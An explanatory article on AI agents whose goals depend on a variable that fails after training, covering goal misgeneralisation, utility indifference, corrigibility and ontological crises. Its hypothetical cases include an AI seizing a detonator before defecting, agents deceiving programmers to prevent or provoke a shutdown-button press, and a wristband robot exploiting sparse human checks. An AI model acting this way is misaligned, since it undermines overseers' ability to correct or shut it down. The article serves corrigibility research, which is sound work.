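# Agents whose objectives depend on a variable that is absent at deployment

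## What it means for an objective to depend on a variable

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Many agents have an objective that depends on one feature of their surroundings, such as a signal, an object, a chance event, an instruction, or a grader that scores their work. That feature is the goal variable. People usually train an agent in one environment and then use it in another, where the goal variable may be unobservable, fixed at one value, connected to something else, or missing entirely. The agent's behaviour is then hard to foresee, partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, developers cannot fully predict which behaviours their training will produce.

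Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two depots, one red and one blue. It carries one parcel per run. A clerk in the office sets a switch to the colour of the depot that ordered the parcel, and a lamp above the loading bay lights up in that colour. During training, the two depots order equally often and the clerk never makes a mistake. The builders give the robot a reward of 1 when the parcel reaches the depot that ordered it, and 0 otherwise. After enough runs, the robot goes to the depot whose colour matches the lamp.

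### Agents, variables and training

The lamp's setting is a random variable, a quantity that can take several values, each with some probability. Here it is red or blue, each with probability one half. The robot's policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

Decision theorists divide a choice into acts, which the agent controls, states, which it does not, and the outcomes that result from the two together. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability: EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o, supposing the agent chooses A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6.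 Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If the same three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

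A utility function that depends on the lamp might be 1 if the robot delivers to the depot that matches the lamp's colour and 0 otherwise. The lamp's setting is then a state, because the robot cannot change it and the value of each act depends on it.

Training gradually adjusts the policy so that its actions earn more reward. The training distribution is the set of situations that training produces, together with their probabilities. Deployment is the use of the agent after training, possibly under a different distribution. The difference can be mild. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about weather reports. In training, the temperatures average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Later reports come from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4°C. A reading of 20°C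 was uncommon in training, but it did occur. A situation is out of distribution when it never or almost never occurred in training, such as an unlit lamp in a building where the lamp had always worked.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that returns a policy for every possible distribution, so their definition includes how the agent responds to changes in the distribution. Under this definition, most of an agent consists of how it would act in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

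### Three things called the objective

The delivery robot's objective can reasonably be described in three ways. Its builders wrote down the objective of getting each parcel to the depot that ordered it. The robot's network may compute a different one, for instance by scoring each route according to whether its endpoint matches the lamp's colour. A visitor who watches the robot for a week will explain its behaviour by ascribing an objective to it, probably that of going where the lamp indicates.

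Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave these three their usual names in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems. The mesa-objective is the criterion the trained system itself uses to select among possible outputs, if it searches over them. The behavioural objective is the one we would infer from the system's behaviour if our inference were perfect.

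A trained system need not have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose it for that purpose, although nothing inside the cap searches for ways to do so. An observer can still ascribe an objective to the cap, but the one that fits exactly may be "behave like a bottle cap", which doesn't help predict anything. The robot could likewise be a set of reflexes in which red light triggers a left turn. Its policy would then depend on the lamp even if it had no internal goal that depended on the lamp.

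If a system has an internal objective, Hubinger and colleagues expect that objective to govern its behaviour after a shift, because the system computes its actions from the objective and no longer from the reward. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might competently pursue either the doors or the red objects.

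Other researchers avoid claims about a system's internals. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour when that behaviour performs the corresponding task well, and they allow that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise contrast the reward the designers intended with the reward the agent appears to optimise.

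Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that ascribing a goal to a system measures anything objective. They argue that it records how well an observer's formal model fits the system. A mouse in a maze might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The same observations support all three, and the formalism gives no way to pick the right level of detail. This objection is serious for an agent whose goal variable is about to fail, because goals that coincide in ordinary conditions can lead to different behavior in new ones. But some ascriptions can still be better than others. If the lamp ever fails to match the clerk's switch, "it goes where the lamp indicates" and "it goes where the order came from" make different predictions, and at least one will be wrong.

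Researchers can also look for evidence of an objective inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes to a goal square. They recovered a coarse map from the network's activations (the numbers that its layers pass along). The map showed the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is stronger evidence that the network represents the goal's location than that it ranks its moves by a goal. When the researchers put a key into mazes that had no door to unlock, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Those figures are consistent with either a weak goal of collecting keys or a mistake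 about whether the key was needed.

### Four ways a goal variable can fail

Suppose that the robot's objective is to end each run at the depot of the lamp's colour. After training, something changes.

| Failure | What happens to the lamp | What becomes of the goal variable |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | The bulb burns out, while the switch in the office still stands at red or blue. | It has a value that the robot cannot see. |
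| Fixed | The switch jams on red. | The robot sees it, but its value never changes. |
| Decorrelated | An electrician connects the lamp to the goods lift, so that it is red when the lift is busy and blue when the lift is free. | It still varies, but no longer with the depot that ordered the parcel. |
| Undefined | The owners install robot and lamp in a building without depots, and the robot's new map has no entry for one. | "The depot of the lamp's colour" refers to nothing in the robot's model of the world. |

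An objective can depend on a variable the agent never observes, and this is not a defect in itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent whose utility is 1 when its action equals a certain variable in the environment and 0 otherwise. The agent never observes that variable, so it has to infer the value from what it does observe. The robot under a burnt-out bulb has the same kind of problem, and how well it can do depends on what other clues it can find in the building.

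Which failure has occurred depends on exactly what the objective is about, and the state of the equipment does not determine that. The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts utility functions by whether their inputs are states of the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states or its own actions. If a robot's utility depended on its camera image of the lamp, its goal variable would never be unobserved. The robot would see a dark lamp, and its behavior would depend on the utility it assigned to that image.

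In Friedl and colleagues' example of a weather-reporting AI, the anemometer, which measures wind, jams and from then on always shows "no wind". A second station's observations determine whether the AI's answers are right, so its utility depends on the actual wind, which still varies although the anemometer no longer measures it. An agent that acts optimally under every shift will ignore the anemometer and answer from its prior probability of wind or from other measurements. If its utility depended instead on matching the anemometer's reading, it could keep answering "no wind" without losing utility. Similarly, when the switch jams, the goal variable becomes fixed if the robot's objective is to follow the lamp, but still varies unobserved if the objective is to serve the orders.

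Decorrelation is the easiest of the four to overlook because nothing has to look wrong. The lamp works and the robot follows it. The problem began in training, where the lamp always matched the order. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both make the same policies optimal under every training distribution. The robot's training was ambiguous in this sense.

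A robot's goal variable is undefined in the strict sense only when its model has no category for the goal object, such as a depot, so that its utility function has nothing to apply to. A robot that knows what a depot is but finds none still has a defined goal, which it can't achieve. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in the same position, in a maze that contains no cheese. If its goal is to obtain cheese, every path scores the same, so all strategies are optimal and aimless wandering looks no different from pursuing cheese. Friedl and colleagues set aside the problem of undefined variables by assuming that the agent's model and the real environment contain the same variables.

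### Breaking down and doing something else

When the lamp is dark, the robot might turn in circles in the loading bay because it has lost its competence. It might instead take every parcel, promptly and undamaged, to the blue depot. The builders would count both as failures, but in the second case the robot is still competent and uses that competence to do something they did not ask for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

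Shah and colleagues produced both an incapable failure and the capable pursuit of a wrong goal in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed just as skilfully as before and was penalised repeatedly. Its reward was heavily negative, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues explain more generally that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents.

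Accidents can be serious too. A robot that stalls across a fire exit may do more damage than one that sends everything to the blue depot. It is also unclear how often failing systems are competent in the relevant sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts, with error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part that recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They tested several 2025 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Model size had no uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently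 on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

This is a good reason not to assume that a failing model must be pursuing some other goal. It does not directly apply to the robot, because Hägele and colleagues did not remove a variable that a learned goal depended on, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time simply because it does not know the right one. Their method is still useful here. One parcel at the blue depot could mean that the robot is broken or that it prefers blue. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs, and Hägele and colleagues generally drew at least 30 samples per question.

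There are two questions about any agent of this kind: what it does once its goal variable has failed, and whether an observer who knew its training and past behaviour could have predicted this. A trial can answer the first, but the answer to the second may still be no. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly what each of two treatments does for the patients it has seen. Its new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one value. The AI might have learned either of two models of the world that agree with every observation so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Similarly, the delivery robot's lamp and order agreed on every training run, so even a complete log cannot show which of the two the robot will follow when they disagree.

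## What a utility maximiser does when the variable is hidden, fixed or never occurs

An ideal agent is easier to predict than a robot known only from its log, because anyone who knows the agent's probabilities and utility function can calculate its choice, even in a situation that has never come up. Some of the results are surprising, and a few have led researchers to propose ways of controlling an AI.

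### A dark lamp

Write t for the value of the goal variable and u(a, t) for the utility of action a when the variable has that value. An agent that sees t takes the action with the highest u(a, t). An agent that can't see t has to average over the values t might have, so it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_t P(t) × u(a, t).

This is the rule from the umbrella example, with the hidden variable in place of the weather. The agent has the same objective as before but less information.

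To see the effect on behaviour, suppose the red depot now places seven in ten of the orders in the robot's building, so the office switch is set to red with probability 0.7. A delivery to the right depot has utility 1, and a delivery to the wrong one has utility -1. There is also a central depot, where staff from either side can collect a parcel the next day. A delivery there has utility 0.6, whichever depot ordered it.

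| Delivery to | Red ordered | Blue ordered | Expected utility with the lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red depot | 1 | -1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (-1) = 0.4 |
| Blue depot | -1 | 1 | 0.7 × (-1) + 0.3 × 1 = -0.4 |
| Central depot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

While the lamp works, the robot always knows which depot yields 1, so it never uses the central one. When the lamp goes dark, the central depot becomes its best choice, and it takes every parcel there. Its goal and its estimate of how often each depot orders haven't changed, but someone who had watched it for a week with the lamp working would probably think it was broken.

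The robot's choice of depot depends on p, the probability of a red order. The red depot's expected utility is p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1, which exceeds the central depot's 0.6 only when p is above 0.8. By the same reasoning, the blue depot is best only when p is below 0.2, and the central depot is best in between.

Other clues can change p. Suppose the packing tape matches the order's colour four times in five. By Bayes' rule, red tape raises the probability of a red order from 0.7 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and the robot goes to the red depot. Blue tape lowers it to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, and the robot goes to the central depot. The robot therefore never goes to the blue depot, although its utility function is symmetric between red and blue.

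The robot earns 1 on every run with the lamp lit and averages 0.6 with it dark, so it would sacrifice as much as 0.4 per run to restore the signal. The tape is worth less, 0.128 per run, because it raises the robot's average from 0.6 to 0.728.

Nobody could have predicted the robot's behaviour in the dark from the lit runs alone. With the lamp on, the robot ignores the central depot whether a delivery there is worth 0.6, 0.3 or -5, because the correct depot is always worth more. In the dark these differences matter, because at 0.3 the central depot would be a worse choice than the red one, which is worth 0.4. Nobody could infer the robot's value for p from the lit runs either, since it doesn't need p when it can see the lamp.

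### A stuck lamp and a rare event

When the switch jams on red and the robot's objective is to follow the lamp, the sum has only one term, u(a, red). The robot maximises it by taking every parcel to the red depot, as it did on every red run in training. Its utilities for blue lamps no longer affect its behaviour, so two robots whose utility functions differ only for blue lamps would now behave identically. A robot whose objective is to serve the orders, and which knows about the jam, goes to the central depot, as it would if the lamp were dark.

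The lamp might also jam on a colour that never came up in training, such as green. An ideal agent's utility function also specifies what the agent values when the lamp is green, but we can't infer this from the agent's past behaviour.

A goal variable can also matter only on rare occasions. Suppose the robot's deliveries count only when an inspector visits. The inspector draws lots and comes on one run in a thousand, and the robot can neither detect the visit nor affect the draw. Call the visit X. Without a visit, the robot's utility is a constant C whatever it does. With a visit, it is u(a), the figure in the last column of the table. The expected utility of an action is then

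P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(a).

The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions. The difference between actions a and b is P(X) × (u(a) - u(b)). As long as P(X) is above zero, the sign of that difference depends only on u. The central depot beats the red one by 0.2 when the inspector is there, and so by 0.0002 overall. A maximiser takes the better option however small the margin, so it would choose the same way if the inspector came once in a trillion runs. On every run, the robot acts exactly as it would if it were certain that the inspector was there.

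The result depends on C being the same for every action. If battery drain reduced utility by 0.001 on each trip, with or without an inspector, the trip to the central depot would gain 0.0006 on average and lose 0.001, so a robot that could stay in the loading bay without losing utility would stay there. The robot must also use the probabilities that hold given X. If the inspector preferred busy days at the red depot, so that nine in ten inspected orders were red, going to the red depot would yield an average utility of 0.8 on inspected runs. The robot would then take every parcel there, including on the many runs that nobody inspects.

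When P(X) = 0, every action is worth exactly C, so the utility function no longer determines what the agent does. Its behaviour depends on whatever tie-breaking rule its designers built in, or is arbitrary. An ideal agent acts the same way whether P(X) is one in a thousand or one in 10^100, but at zero it has no reason to prefer any action. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a practical case, in which operators always switch off a question-answering AI before anyone sees its answer. Such a system has no incentive to manipulate its readers or to give a useful answer.

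An agent may still assign a nonzero probability to an event that never happens after training. If the inspectors stopped coming without notice, an ideal robot would keep delivering for them as long as it gave a visit any chance.

### Indifference by design

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this oddity into a method of control. He imagined an AI whose motives its makers do not fully understand. A person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against its makers. A capable AI would foresee this and take control of the explosives or the person before turning on them. Armstrong aimed to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing anything else about it.

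The method needs a chance event, preferably a quantum measurement, that determines whether the detonator works. The makers arrange for it to work almost always. They then correct the AI's utility in every world where the explosives go off. They subtract the expected utility of those worlds and add the expected utility of the worlds with the same prior history where the detonator fails. The two branches now have equal expected value, so the AI's earlier decisions do not depend on how likely the explosion is.

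In a made-up example, open defection is worth 10 to the AI if the detonator fails and 0 if it works. Disarming the explosives before defecting is worth 9, because the longer plan sometimes goes wrong. If the detonator works 99% of the time, the uncorrected AI values open defection at 0.1, so it disarms the explosives first. After the correction, open defection is worth 10 whether or not the detonator works, so the AI defects openly. It plans for the 1% case in which the detonator fails, as the robot plans for the inspector, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it.

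Armstrong later described a purer version, the false thermodynamic miracle. The operators send the signal "ON" down a wire, and random molecular motion has a tiny chance of overwriting it on the way. The AI's utility is constant unless this happens, so the AI acts as if it will happen. Even after "ON" arrives, the AI keeps planning for the one case in which its actions can still affect its utility, where the miracle overwrote "ON" with an identical "ON". The operators can therefore see what the AI would do if it held a false belief, without having to deceive it.

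The same method also works for question-answering systems, which researchers call oracles. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may answer with a self-fulfilling prophecy. The counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* avoids this. Occasionally and at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and a program scores its accuracy. The oracle earns reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing from influencing its readers. It gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it, even though people read nearly all of its answers.

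Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents that bet on a coin. The first is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The second has accurate beliefs about the coin, but its reward takes a constant value whenever heads comes up. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. The paper calls the second agent's behaviour effective disbelief.

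In an exchange on *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, one participant objected that adjusting an agent's utility is quite different from adjusting its expectations. The designs do differ, because only adjusting the utility leaves the agent with accurate beliefs that it can use for other purposes. But an outside observer may be unable to tell them apart, because expected utility depends on probability and utility only through their product, P(t) × u(a, t). An agent that gives an event twice the weight in its probabilities can therefore choose exactly as one that gives it twice the weight in its utilities.

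### When the agent can influence the event

So far, the agent has had no way to affect X. If its actions do change the probability of X, the expected utility of an action becomes

C + P(X | a) × (u(a) - C),

and the probability no longer drops out. Where u(a) is above C, the agent gains by making X more likely. Where it is below C, the agent gains by preventing X. Take the robot with the dark lamp and set C at 0. If it can lure the inspector in on every run, its expected utility rises from 0.0006 to 0.6. With C at 1, it would do better to lock the inspector out.

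Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a version of this in *Corrigibility* for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has its normal utility while the button is unpressed and receives a fixed amount of utility for shutting down once someone presses it. If the fixed amount is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving its programmers. If it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely, and might do something harmful to provoke one. An amount that exactly matches what the agent could otherwise get removes both incentives, but only while the match lasts. If the agent then wins a lottery, for example, it has more to lose from a shutdown, and the fixed amount is too low.

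Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more everyday example. A robot at the door of a concert hall hands wristbands to adults, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 whenever a human check finds that it assigned a wristband wrongly, but humans check only 1% of guests. If the robot cared only about assigning wristbands correctly and avoiding asking people for identification, it would give them to the guests who look old enough. With the reward for drinks added, it gives one to everybody, because giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young carries an expected penalty of less than 0.01 and adds almost 1 to its expected reward.

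Their remedy is to tie the reward to an event that the robot cannot influence, which they call an unriggable event. One such event is whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification, which depends only on the guest's age. A robot with this reward gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. The calculation has to use the robot's own probabilities, even where they differ from the true ones, because the robot acts on its own.

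Soares and colleagues also tried a correction that keeps the match at all times. If someone presses the button, the agent receives the utility it would have expected had nobody pressed it. This version has no fixed constant, and the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press as such. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent certain that nobody will. They found that this leads to a strange kind of manipulation. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10, and it builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit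 itself to doing damage after any bad outcome, so that someone else presses it.

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, developed the objection in a post that *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* lists as *Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives*. In Fallenstein's example, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that will press the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The agent then evaluates this plan as if the ticket were sure to win. It behaves as though it could make arbitrarily unlikely things happen, as long as it arranges to be shut down when they don't.

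Armstrong's original method is less vulnerable to this problem. His correction compares worlds with the same history up to the chance event, so if the agent has already lost a lottery, it has lost in both branches, and the explosion brings no compensation. Fallenstein accepted this difference and found no way to build an improbability drive when the agent cannot influence the chance event, but did not prove that none exists. The problem returns if the agent can influence the event, because it can then arrange for the detonator to work unless it wins the lottery, and plan as if it had won.

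### The cost in bad bets

Fallenstein's second objection applies even when the agent cannot influence the chance event. The agent still acts on probabilities that differ wildly from everyone else's, and someone can profit from that. Suppose the chance of the shutdown signal failing is one in 10^100. The agent arranges for someone to press the button and offers a businessperson a bet. The agent hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and receives ten times as much if it fails. Both sides think the deal is excellent, but the agent will almost certainly lose everything.

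An agent like this also fails to prepare for the event it disregards. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a construction site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Under their correction, the agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. They note that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles.

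Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, showed that better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict. The proof uses two conditions that look reasonable for an agent that should be indifferent to some event and otherwise pursue a utility function U. Under the sane pure bets condition, if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent must prefer the one with the higher expected U. The weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer an action that does better than another both if the event happens and if it does not. An agent that violated weak indifference could be sacrificing utility just to change the event's probability.

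In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care which wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues persuasively for peace, so the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet is on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
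|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | -0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, then under sane betting the agent prefers the bet on Southland, which has an expected utility of 0.8 against 0.1. Under weak indifference, it would rather send the courier to Southland with the same bet, because this saves the fee whoever wins. But once the courier is going to Southland, the agent prefers the bet on Northland under sane betting, and under weak indifference it would rather send the courier to Northland with that bet. This is the option it started with, so its preferences are circular. Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

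Given this result, designers can still choose which condition to give up and when. In the discussion under *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem*, one reader proposed an agent that, like the robot with its inspector, cares only about what happens while a switch is on. Such an agent avoids the circle, but another reader pointed out that it will bet at arbitrarily poor odds that the switch will be on. The first reader agreed but doubted this was a flaw, since an AI with a shutdown button perhaps should not arrange good outcomes for itself in case someone presses it. A third reader questioned the indifference conditions themselves, because a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly.

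Whether these bets are mistakes depends on which utility function we use to judge them. The robot that works only for the inspector makes no error by its own utility function, because a loss on an uninspected run doesn't lower its utility. The loss falls on the people who wanted their parcels on ordinary days. In Audere's example, an agent built to make paperclips accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. Its designers wanted paperclips in both cases, so the bet is a loss for them.

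*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Thornley proves that, together with some other conditions, this makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. The chance of an early shutdown then doesn't affect the agent's choices, much as the chance of an explosion doesn't affect those of Armstrong's AI. Thornley argues that such agents would still be useful.

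### What the calculation requires

All of these results assume an agent with probabilities and a utility function. Armstrong states this assumption openly, since his method works only if the AI implements a utility function that its makers can change or at least check. A trained network may have neither probabilities nor a utility function. For example, if the delivery robot is only a set of reflexes, it contains no 0.7 or 0.6 to multiply.

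Training with a working lamp would not lead the network to store the red depot's share of the orders or the reward at the central depot. When the lamp is lit, the best policy is to go where it indicates, whether the red depot places half the orders or nine tenths of them, and whatever the reward at the central depot, as long as it is below 1. A network that stored neither figure would earn full reward. When the lamp went dark, it might still go to the central depot, but it might equally stop in the loading bay or turn left out of habit.

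The gap between an ideal agent and a trained one is wider for rare events. An ideal agent behaves the same way whether the inspector comes once in a thousand runs or once in 10^100, but a training process can only respond to the rewards it gives. The robot would learn slowly if the inspector came once in a thousand runs. At once in 10^100, no inspector would ever come during training, so every delivery would earn the same reward and the network could not learn where the parcels should go.

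## When the variable has no place in the agent's model of the world

A robot with a dark lamp doesn't know which depot placed the order, but its model of the world still includes both depots. An agent that keeps learning may replace its model, and the new one may not include the thing its utility function is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model contains. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

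Designers could avoid the crisis by making utility depend only on the agent's observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change something in the world. Any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

### The diamond maximiser

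The standard illustration is an AI that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Researchers picked diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the builders know about atoms but not nuclei. In the AI's model, atoms are basic objects, carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of its neighbours. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that have four type-6 neighbours.

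The AI then discovers that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no objects of type 6. The old utility function has no term for protons, so it doesn't determine what the AI should count now. Common sense suggests counting nuclei with six protons, since that is what carbon atoms were all along, but this leaves some cases open. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, so it is heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. No experiment can settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, because that is a question about what to value.

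Suppose an ideal agent's utility is the amount of diamond in universes where carbon atoms are basic, and zero in all other universes, and nobody repairs this utility function. Given the evidence for nuclear physics, the AI assigns almost all of its probability to universes where its actions don't affect its utility. These universes drop out of the comparison between actions, just as the uninspected runs did for the robot that worked only for an inspector, so the AI plans for the few improbable universes that remain. For example, the universe might consist of basic atoms and contain an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and it is hard to say what that would look like to us. If the AI gave zero probability to all universes where its actions affect its utility, every action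 would have the same expected utility.

An AI could have this problem without discovering any new physics. It might find a more efficient way to represent molecules in its model, in which the number 6 no longer stands for carbon.

*Model-based Utility Functions*, which introduced the agent with an unobserved target, suggests writing the goal as a specification that the agent matches against whatever model it learns. The specification could include text, images or tables of numbers. If nothing in the model matches, the paper predicts that the agent will fail or keep searching its environment for something that does. This makes the goal less dependent on one format, but the specification can match the wrong thing. For example, photographs of diamonds might also match cut glass.

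### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposed a procedure for transferring a utility function from an old model to a new one. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A table T^x gives the probabilities of the state changes for each action x, and another table, A, gives the probabilities of the sensor readings for each state.

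The procedure looks for a translation φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates to. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and to match their states one to one if the models have the same structure. He also uses a second translation, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, although it need not be an exact inverse. The two translations are good if each model can simulate the other:

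1. Start from a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and check that the two models also predict similar sensor readings.
5. Adjust φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

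The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and it is large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. The total is

Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

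In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. This was the best result of ten runs:

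| New cell | Old cell it translates to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation is much less exact in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3, which always takes it to new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so it ends up in cell 3 or 4. The second translation sends old cell 4 to new cell 5, and old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The old model therefore gives new cell 4, the correct cell, a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and gives new cell 5 about 0.50. This error doesn't affect the agent's goal, because its utility depends only on the right end, where the translation is exact.

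A different goal would show the problem. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same translation would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3, the middle cell, a utility of 0.503. The agent would then consider the middle cell about half as good as its target because the middle cell resembles two old cells equally well. Nothing in the agent's original goal implies that value.

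Even the right end is open to some doubt, because the old fourth cell was both the end of the corridor and the cell three steps from the left. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. His procedure chooses the end only because his measure of mismatch rewards preserving the sensor reading. The measure scores predictions and ignores utility, so it could merge two states that look almost the same to the agent but that its builders value very differently.

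De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. Even in this small corridor, the program found several solutions that no small change could improve.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which an old theory's variable is guaranteed to translate into a new theory's terms. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly, such as temperature. Suppose we take two cups of water from a well-stirred tank. We can estimate the tank's temperature from either cup, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one cup from the other. A latent variable with both of these properties is natural. The paper shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee, provided that the old theory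 correctly predicted the two parts of the world (here, the cups) and the new one uses latent variables to explain all the interactions between them. A goal about the water's temperature could therefore survive a change of theory, but there is no such guarantee for a goal about the exact position of one molecule, because we can't recover that position from each cup separately. Even for a natural variable, someone still has to find the corresponding variable in the new theory.

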